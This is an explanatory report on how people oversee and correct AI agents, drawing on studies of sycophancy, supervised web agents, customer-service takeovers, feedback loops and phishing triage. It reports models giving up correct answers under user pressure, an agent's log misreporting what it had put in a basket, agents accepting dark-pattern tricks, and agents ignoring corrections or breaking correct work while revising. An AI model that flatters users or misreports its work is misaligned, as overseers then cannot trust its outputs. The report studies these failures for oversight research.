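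In a survey, the good judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, these other judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Unlike the good judges, they became stricter with the next defendants after hearing that someone in an unrelated case had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate about 12 percentage points lower two work periods later.

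A similar explanation fits Kesavan and Kushwaha's car-parts result, though the result does not establish it. A product with growing sales has a short history for a tool to learn from, so a merchant who talks to garages may know things that are not in the data. For an old product, the sales record probably already contains most of what she knows.

The break-even condition for review means that a person needs stronger evidence to override a more accurate system. Suppose the invoice agent gets 95 per cent of entries right, and the accountant feels that some amounts look too high. Like the odd-looking dates, this feeling is a real clue, three times as common with wrong entries as with right ones. But if she changes every entry that looks too high, she will change about six right entries for every wrong one. A call from a supplier saying that an invoice has been reissued is much stronger evidence.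 If such calls are 100 times as common with wrong entries as with right ones, an entry that prompts one is wrong about 84 per cent of the time.

The weak clue does harm only when the accountant changes the entry without looking at the invoice. Many of the overrides in these studies had to be made without such a check, since no manager can know in advance how long an applicant will stay. The accountant can often check, which is one reason to expect her to do better than the hiring managers did.

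### What a model does with a wrong correction

Unlike the risk score a judge sees, a language model's answer may change when the user disagrees with it, because the objection becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next reply. If the accountant tells the agent that a correct adjustment is wrong, the agent may defend the adjustment, recalculate it, or apologise and change it. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with the user sycophancy.

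Early chat models were easily swayed when users challenged their answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts that just asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy, and that ChatGPT often failed to defend a correct answer against an invalid argument.

Some of the best-known figures are easy to misread because they count good and bad changes to answers together. SycEval, a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues, asked a model questions in mathematics and medicine and then disputed its answers. *FIGS* (2026) describes the four levels of pressure: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, an argument, and an invented citation, each added to the ones before. The overall rate of sycophancy was near 58 per cent, according to *PARROT* (2025), but most of the changes were from wrong to right. A user whose objection was correct would want those changes. The harmful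 changes are those from right to wrong, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls regressive sycophancy and measures separately.

Small models perform poorly when researchers separate the two. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested one Qwen and one Llama model with several styles of pressure, including appeals to authority and emotion.

| Model | Right answers changed to wrong under pressure | Wrong answers changed to right under pressure |
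|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 41.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama | 43.1% | 14.0% |

At these rates, disputing every answer would lower either model's accuracy unless it started below about 25 per cent.

However, models differ widely in how often they change an answer after an objection. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), an objection with no content flipped 38.6 per cent of the tested answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7 per cent from Mistral-7B and 0.8 per cent from Gemma-2-9B. All three are small, older models, so these figures are weak evidence of how a current agent would behave.

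The best evidence on the leading models of 2026 comes from Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). They ran about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven frontier models. Each replay contained a question, an answer the model was committed to, and one scripted line from the user. A matching replay omitted the user's line, so that changes the model would have made anyway did not count as sycophancy.

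Models differed in how they responded when users challenged their answers. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without writing out any working. In general, the models that gave way most when the user asserted the opposite answer were not the ones that gave way most when the user only expressed doubt. Models changed their answers much more often when they were nearly undecided, but they sometimes changed answers they were certain of.

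Whether a model can reason before replying to an objection seems to matter a great deal. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the balance between giving up right answers and repairing wrong ones depends on how much the model may write first. When it can reason, even an objection that contains no information can prompt it to recheck its answer usefully. *Not One Belief* found that such objections led models to abandon correct answers and did not repair wrong ones. The two findings may be compatible, because *Not One Belief* studied conversational questions, many with short factual answers. A model can redo a calculation, but it may not be able to correct a misremembered date by reasoning.

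The agent's agreement is therefore poor evidence that the accountant's correction was right. She learns more if the agent goes back to the invoice and shows how it reached the figure. The way she objects may matter too, because if she states the figure she expects, the agent can adopt it, which it can't do if she only asks it to recalculate. These experiments mostly tested challenges to one answer at a time, so they don't show how often an agent halfway through a ledger would accept a wrong instruction.

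### When the reviewer's answer is wrong

Even an expert with a fully worked solution can be wrong about which answer needs correcting. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically do one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. Each calculation had an answer that could be checked but not easily guessed. Where the answer was a formula, the researchers asked for its value at particular numbers, so that equivalent formulas written differently would not be mistaken for different answers.

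OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and no human hints, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. Its score looked lower at first because several of its answers did not match the experts' solutions. Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts and found subtle errors in those solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer proved right in each of these cases.

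Astra's one real failure was on a problem that no agent solved and whose solution involved some play on the wording of the question. Most of the disagreements between Astra and the original solutions were therefore the experts' mistakes. In those cases, a reviewer who changed Astra's answer to match the original solution would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and would have had a specialist's working to justify it.

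The result has some limits. Each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition, so a second run might give a slightly different score. The two sides were not always independent, because some of the experts had used AI tools on their own solutions. The calculations were also well defined and used known methods. Chandra and colleagues think physicists are still needed to choose the problems, and report from their own experience that agents are poor at switching to a simpler question when the first is too hard.

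Weaker agents also attempted the 50 problems. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, solved 21 with web search. On a problem about a four-dimensional black hole, both GLM and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used formulas from a paper on the five-dimensional case without adapting them, a mistake a specialist would probably notice. An expert who overruled an agent whenever it disagreed with the original solution would usually have been right about GLM but wrong about Astra.

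## Stepping in while an agent is working

A reviewer can recheck finished work as often as she likes, but someone who steps in during a run has to find the error while the agent is still working. The research institute Data & Society (2026) treats failure as a normal part of agents' work, because agents can make mistakes both when turning a goal into a plan and when carrying it out. Its researchers studied oversight in a computational biology laboratory and, according to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, concluded that a supervisor has to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and step in before a small error grows.

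Suppose the invoice agent matches a £4,000 invoice to the wrong supplier at step 14 and will post the payment at step 20. To prevent the loss, the accountant has to follow the run, understand what the agent has already done with the bad match, and stop the agent before step 20. She then has to hand the work back so that the agent uses her correction, or it may repeat the mistake on the next invoice.

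### How much a supervisor adds

Several experiments have compared supervised runs with unsupervised ones. The best known used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their success rates are out of date, but the experiments still help explain where the gains came from.

CowPilot is a browser extension that shows each action the agent proposes, waits up to five seconds, and then carries it out unless the person objects. The person can also pause the agent, do a few steps herself and let it resume, and the software adds her steps to the agent's history. Huq, Wang and colleagues (*CowPilot*, 2025) tested it on 27 web tasks from a standard benchmark, with three of the researchers acting as the supervisors.

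| Who did the task | Success | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, the success rate nearly doubled, although supervisors did only 15.2 per cent of the steps. The benchmark fixed the goals in advance, so the gain probably came from correcting errors rather than giving the agent new information. Supervisors often stepped in when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or clicked something plainly wrong, such as the "Customers" tab when it was looking for an order.

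The share of steps understates how much the person did, though. The agent took the last step in 52 per cent of the supervised tasks, hardly more than the 48 per cent it completed alone. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from tasks the person finished, and much less from corrections that let the agent finish. With the weaker Llama model, the person did almost half the steps, and success was 8 points lower than when people worked without an agent.

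The supervisors had built the tool, and Huq and colleagues acknowledge that the order in which they did the tasks may have affected the results. The 6-point lead over a person working alone amounts to fewer than two of the 27 tasks. The gain over the agent alone is much too large to dismiss as a difference of a task or two, but people who know neither the tool nor the tasks might achieve less.

#### Simulated supervisors

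*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft prototype with language models playing the user. The agents ran on GPT-4o and answered 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web browsing, reading files and writing code. The simulated user commented on the agent's plan, helped when the agent asked, and supplied an answer if the agent didn't give one.

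The system answered 30.3 per cent of the questions correctly on its own. It reached 42.6 per cent with a stronger model, o4-mini, as the user, and 51.9 per cent with GPT-4o as the user and notes on each question, including a human-written plan for solving it.

The agent asked for help on 4.3 per cent of questions with the stronger model and 10 per cent with the notes. Even if every request had turned a failure into a success, the requests would explain only about 4 of the 12 points gained with the stronger model and 10 of the 22 gained with the notes. Apart from chance, the rest came from comments on the plan or from answers that the simulated user itself gave.

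In the version with notes, the simulated user gave the final answer to 18 per cent of the questions, and the notes often contained the correct answer. Mozannar and colleagues tuned the simulated user's instructions so that it rarely gave the agent the answer. It still did so in 6 per cent of the cases where the agent answered, a figure that excludes the questions the simulated user answered itself. Much of the 22-point gain may therefore come from information the agent didn't have, which was sometimes the answer itself.

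The stronger model had no such notes, so its 12-point gain is better evidence that advice can correct an agent. But when o4-mini ran the agents itself, without a user, the system scored 42.5 per cent on a different set of GAIA questions. The comparison is therefore rough, but a company might have gained as much by upgrading the agent as by adding a supervisor.

Mozannar and colleagues regard these gains as a lower bound, since a real person can step in at any time. That seems too optimistic, because a real person can also be busy with something else and seldom has a worked-out plan for the task.

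#### Real users with their own preferences

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) studied real and simulated users working on three tasks: planning a trip, analysing a table of data, and writing a research paper's section on earlier work. The 99 real users worked with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, 50 for each task. They could message the agent at any time or edit the shared work directly.

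Users preferred the joint result to the one the agent produced alone in 86 per cent of cases for travel, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for the research section. The figure for the research section is based on 50 sessions, so the true rate could be from about 53 to 79 per cent.

The agent working alone had only the opening request, whereas people in the joint sessions could add details about what they wanted, such as a dislike of early flights. The win rates therefore reflect both new information and corrected errors, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. New information may have had the larger effect, since unstated preferences matter a good deal in travel planning, which had the highest win rate. People may also favour a plan they helped to make.

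In the simulated part, GPT-4o played a user with hidden information about the task, and each session had a limit of 30 steps. The table shows the results when GPT-4o also ran the agent. Quality is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Finished, agent alone | Finished, with simulated user | Quality if finished, agent alone | Quality if finished, with simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 87.3% | 73.5% | 0.591 | 0.667 |
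| Data analysis | 99.1% | 89.1% | 0.408 | 0.434 |
| Research section | 96.0% | 97.0% | 0.583 | 0.658 |

Collaboration improved the quality of finished work, but two of the tasks were finished less often. If unfinished tasks score zero, collaboration lowers the average score from 0.52 to 0.49 for travel and from 0.40 to 0.39 for data analysis, and raises it from 0.56 to 0.64 for the research section. Real users always got a result because they kept working until the task was finished.

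### Following the run

Few people want to watch an agent all the time. Mozannar and colleagues also observed 12 real users, and one said that constant watching "defeats the whole purpose". In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners skipped or stopped reading the reasoning their agents displayed because there was too much of it or it took too long to read.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 users each ran three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online basket, collecting all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Users could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse important actions. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result, including ten of the 12 aquarium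 calculations.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. Another user saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." In the pizza task, one user read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, though the basket contained only two.

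Looking away made it harder to step in later. When users came back to a run, some understood its state from the summary, but others struggled. One said that after missing the moment, "it's hard for me to go back".

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried shorter ways of presenting a run. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished results using three formats. They correctly judged 39 per cent of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed.

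Each format came with different questions, so these figures are weak evidence that one format is better. The users' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a reasonable process, such as matching invoices to purchase orders, and still misread an amount.

In a final study, 12 people used a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. They found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's result than people using the old interface (0.85). A study this small could easily fail to detect a real gain in accuracy. But if the pattern holds, the new interface saves time and makes people less likely to suspect the errors they miss.

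### Acting before the harm is done

Even a supervisor who sees a bad action may not stop it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success in intervening as much once such an action was visible.

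Planning therefore seems to work more by preventing bad actions than by helping people rescue a run. Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings suggest why a stop button is not enough: people also had to recognise a risky moment as one that needed their judgement. The accountant may watch the agent select a supplier at step 14 without realising that this is the decision that matters. (Deciding in advance where to pause is one way to mark such moments.)

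#### Manipulative web pages

Some web designers deliberately make risky moments hard to recognise. They use tricks called dark patterns to push visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, for example by pre-ticking a box that consents to data sharing. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites, each with one such trick, and first tested six agents on them without supervision.

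Some agents noticed a trick and went along with it anyway. Claude 3.7, for example, saw a duplicate item in its shopping basket and still checked out. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the 16 tricks and stopping to ask the user on the other five.

Tang and colleagues then had 22 people do eight of the tasks alone and supervise Operator on the other eight. The supervisors watched a recording of Operator and could pause it, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the task. On ten of the 16 tasks, people avoided the trick more often when supervising than when working alone. They avoided it equally often on four and less often on two.

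This comparison makes the supervisors look more effective than they were, because Operator avoided most of the tricks without them. The five cases in which Operator stopped to ask are more useful, because the person made the decision in those.

| Trick | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
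| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

About 11 people did each task in each condition, so the differences in the last two rows amount to one or two people. The differences in the first two rows are more convincing. Having an agent stop and ask may have helped people notice a box they would otherwise have clicked past.

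People often ended a run when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Ending the run protected them from a trick even when they had not recognised it, but it also left the task undone.

Supervising also narrowed what people looked at, an effect that Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Several participants looked only at the product Operator had chosen and missed misleading claims about the others. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Supervisors reported noticing no manipulation in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent for people working alone. The difference is small, but the comments suggest that the accountant could make the same mistake, checking the purchase order the agent picked and never seeing the better match below it.

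### Handing the work back

If an agent ignores or misunderstands a correction, the supervisor has to step in again or finish the job herself. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65 per cent of their 150 sessions with real users. Agents worked without telling the user what they were doing, or gave poor summaries of what they had done. In 40 per cent of the sessions, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by disregarding earlier messages. One agent did not act on the user's suggestions and kept running into the same problem with its code.

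The 12 users of Magentic-UI had similar trouble. They could change the plan during a run, but the agent did not always adapt. One complained that it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Several wanted to go back to the step where an error occurred, change it, and rerun the task from there. They would then not have had to tell the agent which of its later conclusions no longer held.

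Whether the person has to wait for the agent also matters. Shao and colleagues built a version of their system in which the person and the agent had to take turns, and asked 20 professional travel planners and data analysts to compare it with one that let them step in while the agent kept working. Seventy per cent preferred the version without turns. The quality of the results was almost the same, so the advantage was mainly in how the work felt.

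The agents in these studies ran mostly on GPT-4o, and newer models may follow a changed plan more reliably.

### Rescuing customers at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports the largest test of live intervention, which took place at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen customer-service workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, while still answering the other chats themselves. Another 345 workers handled every chat without the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the experiment, so the researchers could compare each worker's results before and during it.

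The supervisors could watch the AI's chats and take over at any time. But workers on the platform handled about three chats at once on average, too many to follow closely. Alibaba therefore added an algorithm that prompted the worker to step in when a request exceeded the AI's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. After taking over, the worker finished the chat instead of handing it back to the AI.

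Across all chats, service became 3.2 per cent faster, saving about 15 seconds on an average chat of nearly eight minutes. Customers' ratings and the share who came back about the same problem within a week did not change significantly.

The averages combine opposite effects on ratings. Chats suitable for the AI, which made up only 5.8 per cent of the total, became 16.8 per cent shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The other chats, which people handled from start to finish, became 1.8 per cent shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. This is probably because the AI had taken over some of the supervisors' work, so they switched away from these customers less often.

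#### Which rescues worked

The AI finished only 35 per cent of its 11,069 chats without a takeover. The researchers judged the rest by matching each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The table shows how the AI's chats differed from their matches.

| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
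| No takeover | 35.0% | −64.6% | no clear change | −0.86 |
| Algorithm detected a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Worker stepped in before the algorithm | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| Algorithm detected an upset customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |

After a technical failure, workers restored service to the usual human standard, though it took longer. They mostly failed to do so when the algorithm had detected an upset customer. Those chats took the longest and had the lowest ratings, and more of the customers had to come back. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, ratings still fell, but slightly fewer customers had to come back, a difference that could be due to chance.

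A failed rescue here means that the customer fared worse than if a person had handled the whole chat. Nobody tested whether stepping in made things worse than letting the AI carry on, because every chat that the algorithm flagged went to a worker.

The experiment also didn't randomise which customers became upset. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker, but they could not identify customers in the other group who would have lost patience with an AI. The upset customers may have been harder to please from the start, and this kind of selection also distorts logs of interventions. The overall effects don't have this weakness, because Alibaba assigned the workers at random.

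The ratings also partly reflect how customers felt about talking to an AI. In chats without a takeover, customers gave ratings 0.86 points lower than in the matched human chats, although they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. The researchers attribute the lower ratings to the AI's communication style. That style accounts for much less of the failure with upset customers, who did come back more often.

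#### Why workers tried less

When workers took over from the AI with an upset customer, they replied more slowly and wrote less than in other takeovers. They also asked for less information, offered fewer solutions and took less initiative. Their messages, which the researchers had rated by a language model, showed about as much empathy as those in other takeovers.

The researchers' explanation is learned helplessness, a state in which people stop trying because they believe their actions make no difference. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers put in less effort because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around. Nobody measured what the workers believed, so the explanation is an inference from their behaviour.

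The timing of the takeovers fits this explanation. The algorithm tended to detect upset customers late in the chat, after frustration had built up. Technical takeovers and those that workers started themselves came much earlier, and workers put similar effort into both. When a takeover happens therefore seems to matter more than whether a person or an algorithm triggers it. But workers decided for themselves when to step in, and they may have chosen chats that looked easier to save.

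Pay may also have contributed. Workers earned a quality-based bonus for chats they handled entirely themselves, but their pay for the AI's chats depended on the number of chats, regardless of who resolved them. They therefore had little financial reason to spend ten minutes on an angry customer in one of the AI's chats. Pay can't be the whole explanation, because the same rule covered technical failures, where workers made more effort.

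Alibaba could have some workers only supervise, so that they notice problems sooner. The researchers warn that these workers would face frustrated customers all day and might become less familiar with ordinary service work. The company would also lose the improvement in the other chats, because that improvement depended on the same people doing both jobs.

The other obvious remedy is an earlier alarm, but one that went off at the first sign of impatience would also call workers to many chats that the AI could have settled. *CURA* (2026) describes an alarm for agents that operate computers. It keeps a running total of warning signs in the agent's behaviour and goes off at a threshold chosen to limit false alarms. A stricter limit on false alarms interrupts the supervisor less often but delays the alarm, and with upset customers, the later takeovers went badly.

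## Reviewing finished work and sending it back

A reviewer of finished work does not have to keep up with the agent. The accountant can open the ledger the next morning, find entries with the wrong date, and ask the agent in a note for a corrected version. But people often miss silent defects, and the ledger improves only if she finds the faults and describes them clearly enough for the agent to act on. The agent must then fix what caused them and leave the correct entries alone.

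Suppose 50 of the 1,000 entries in a ledger are wrong. A reviewer reports 20 of them and the agent repairs 18. If the revision also spoils 1 per cent of the 950 correct entries, the ledger gains about eight correct entries overall. If it spoils 2 per cent, the ledger ends up with slightly fewer correct entries than before.

### Upwork's freelance jobs

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work for the online freelance marketplace Upwork, tested this cycle in *UpBench* on 322 jobs that Upwork clients had already paid freelancers to do. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 pass-or-fail criteria for each job. In one sample job on Upwork's website, for example, the client wanted a spreadsheet of US banks, and every row needed a phone number. A job counted as complete only if the AI agent's work met all the critical and important criteria. When it didn't, an expert marked the failed criteria and explained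 why they failed, and the agent tried again using those comments.

| Model | Complete at first attempt | Complete after one round of feedback | Share of reworked jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Upwork advertises an increase of "up to 70%", which is GPT-5's 14-point gain expressed as a percentage of its low starting rate. The most striking figure is for data science, where Claude's rate rose from 64 to 93 per cent, but that category had only 14 jobs, so the gain is four jobs.

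Experts spent about 20 minutes on each review, according to VentureBeat. Since roughly four in five of the reworked jobs failed again, each one that passed took about 85 to 110 minutes of expert time. That could still be worth paying for on a job that would take a freelancer days, but probably not on a $10 job, the low end of Upwork's usual range for these jobs.

Upwork chose simple, well-defined jobs priced under $500. Such jobs make up less than 6 per cent of its business. The company earns its money from human freelancers, so it has an interest in showing that agents need them. The models date from 2025, and the agents had no web access, which some of the jobs required. Their success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well current agents would do.

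The design also made it impossible for review to lower the completion rate, because the agents revised only failed jobs and completed jobs kept their pass. Ordinary review carries that risk, since reviewers sometimes send back work that was right.

### Whether a second attempt would have done as well

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they never gave the agents a second attempt without feedback, so some of the failed jobs might have passed on a second try anyway.

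*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did include this control. In one of its tests, five models each had up to five attempts at each of 30 tasks that required specialist knowledge. The table shows how many of the requirements that a model failed at first were met in its best later attempt.

| What the model received before trying again | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, a fresh attempt | 36.5% |
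| Its earlier answers and the news that they had failed | 34.4% |
| Criticism from a model that did not know the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| Criticism from a model that knew the criteria | 73.8% |

Vague feedback led to successful repairs no more often than another try without feedback. Feedback from a critic that knew the criteria about doubled that rate. The critics were AI models, so the figures don't measure how well people write feedback.

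Telling a model only that its work failed can be enough if the model can work out what to fix. Claude Sonnet's success rate on coding tasks was 17 to 26 percentage points higher when it learned only that its code had failed than when it made fresh attempts. Two other models gained almost nothing from the same feedback.

*CodeHOI* (2026) ran a similar control with Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote code for animations of hands handling objects while another AI reviewed the results. Revising with feedback did at least as well as starting over and used less computing. It also made the reviewer's approval more reliable. Of the results the reviewer accepted, 9 of 12 were right, compared with 3 of 7 in the control, though these numbers are small.

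Asking a model to find its own faults is less dependable. *RefineBench* (2025) reports that most models improved their answers little on their own but a lot when given specific feedback. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), three methods that had agents write down lessons from their failures did not consistently beat simply retrying.

Upwork's experts knew the criteria, so their feedback most resembled the kind that worked in these experiments. It probably helped more than a second attempt alone would have, but nobody knows how much of the 11 to 14 points came from the feedback.

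Specific feedback still fails if the agent doesn't act on it. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 842 revisions, and it classified 22 per cent as addressing none of the feedback. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs and was supposed to decline off-topic questions, but it answered one about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. When told that it should have declined, it kept the answer and changed only the side job it recommended. It failed all five attempts this way.

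### Repairing the cause

The accountant reports what she can see, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. If the agent corrects only that payment, the matching rule behind it will produce the same error next month.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 12 software bugs that needed only short fixes but that no agent had solved. The best agents found the right file every time, but in ten cases they treated the symptom or misjudged how far the fix should reach. For example, a bug in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, doubled a figure's resolution when someone saved it and reopened it on certain Macs. The agent changed four files that display figures, but the correct fix was three lines in the code that saves them.

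Those 12 bugs are extreme cases, because every agent had failed on them. In a broader sample of security flaws, *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) found that 34 of the 153 patches by OpenAI's Codex that had seemed to work (22 per cent) fixed a symptom rather than the cause. The rate for another repair system, Kumushi, was 15 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance.

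These were first attempts to fix a reported bug, not revisions after a review. But a bug report resembles a reviewer's note, since it describes what went wrong and leaves the agent to find the cause. A reviewer who knows the cause should therefore name it. If she doesn't know it, she can ask the agent to look for other entries with the same fault, which would at least show whether the problem extends beyond the one she noticed.

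### What a revision breaks

In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five agents that search the web and write long reports. A language model played the user. It read each report and requested a change, such as adding a missing point, and the agent revised the report. People checked that the simulated requests were realistic.

The agents made over 90 per cent of the requested changes. But when the request concerned content, the revision also weakened or removed 31 per cent of the required points that the report had already covered. Revising a report that covered 12 of 20 required points would add about one point and weaken or remove nearly four. Four of the five agents produced less complete reports on average after revision, even though the feedback had pointed out a real gap.

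When the user said only "reflect on your current report and revise it", the agents damaged about 13 per cent of the points. Specific feedback therefore produced the requested change but led to more damage elsewhere. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents edit more aggressively when they have a specific target.

Later revisions also undid changes made in earlier ones. Perplexity's agent met 90 per cent of the requests after the first revision, but after the third it met only 66 per cent of all the requests made so far. Agents did better when they received several requests at once, so a reviewer has good reason to finish reading before sending anything back.

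Turning the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan reduced the damage from 30 to 16 per cent for OpenAI's agent, and giving the revision to a separate model reduced it to 11 per cent. Neither method stopped the revised reports from citing sources that didn't support their claims. These agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones may edit more carefully. But Yen and colleagues also found that recent models broke requirements they had previously met, more often in tasks with many criteria than in coding.

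With code, a team can rerun its tests after each revision. Without tests, someone has to reread everything, as the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. More rounds don't necessarily lead to a better result. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that the number of rounds did little to predict whether a project accepted an agent's code, after accounting for how much the reviewers engaged with it.

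### Reviewing verdicts on suspicious emails

Some reviewers only accept or reject the agent's conclusion, without sending anything back. Microsoft sells an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick them into revealing passwords or opening harmful files). *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the company's own trial of the agent with 167 outside security analysts.

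Each analyst judged 25 real emails and could earn more by being fast and accurate. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious at the top. A second group saw the emails in the same order but did not know about the agent, and a third saw them in random order without the agent's help. The agent had made no errors on the 93 emails in the original sample, so Bono created some by giving emails wrong verdicts with plausible reasons. Each analyst's queue contained one false alarm and one missed attack.

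| Agent's verdict | Analysts right, with agent | Analysts right, without agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 46% | 52% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 54% | 83% |

Seeing the agent's verdict made analysts much better at recognising harmless emails and much worse at catching attacks the agent had missed. It made no clear difference for emails the agent called malicious.

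In Microsoft's main result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono calculated this figure by assuming that analysts review only the emails the agent flags and the system closes the rest automatically. About 83 per cent of the gain comes from that shorter queue, and the rest from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

Analysts who checked the emails the agent had cleared caught more than half of the planted attacks, which nobody would have seen under automatic closing. Bono still argues that these checks have little point, because the analysts mostly agree with the agent. If five of 100 cleared emails were malicious, which is the error rate Bono gave the analysts, then at the trial's rates analysts would catch about three and wrongly flag about 13 harmless emails. That might be worthwhile for a bank but not for a small company.

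In the trial, review also made correct work worse. The agent identified every malicious email in the original sample, but analysts rejected 12 per cent of those correct warnings. Their review could improve the results only if the agent were less accurate, because they would reject almost half of its false alarms.

### Subject knowledge and recovery from errors

People who know their subject seem to be better at getting an agent back on track. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each session and rated the user's knowledge of the task. An accountant who had never programmed in Python would count as an expert if she told Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and caught the case the script mishandled.

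In sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, novices reached a verified success (for example, passing tests) 4 per cent of the time and experts 15 per cent. Novices reached at least partial success in 60 per cent of these sessions, and users at intermediate level or above did so in about 80 per cent. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for other users.

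Most of the benefit therefore came from a working knowledge of the subject, and a background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other jobs.

Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, but this can't remove a circularity in the expertise ratings. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so someone whose corrections happened to work may have looked more expert. Anthropic also can't tell from this analysis whether anyone later used the code.

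### Supervising a physics paper

Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, spent the last two weeks of December 2025 supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation. His account, which Anthropic published in 2026, describes many rounds of review on one piece of work. He allowed himself only text prompts, so he had to make every correction through Claude and could not edit a file or paste in a calculation of his own.

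The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. At one point in its distribution, called the Sudakov shoulder, the usual approximations break down, and Schwartz wanted a corrected prediction. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself. He first asked the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and all of them failed.

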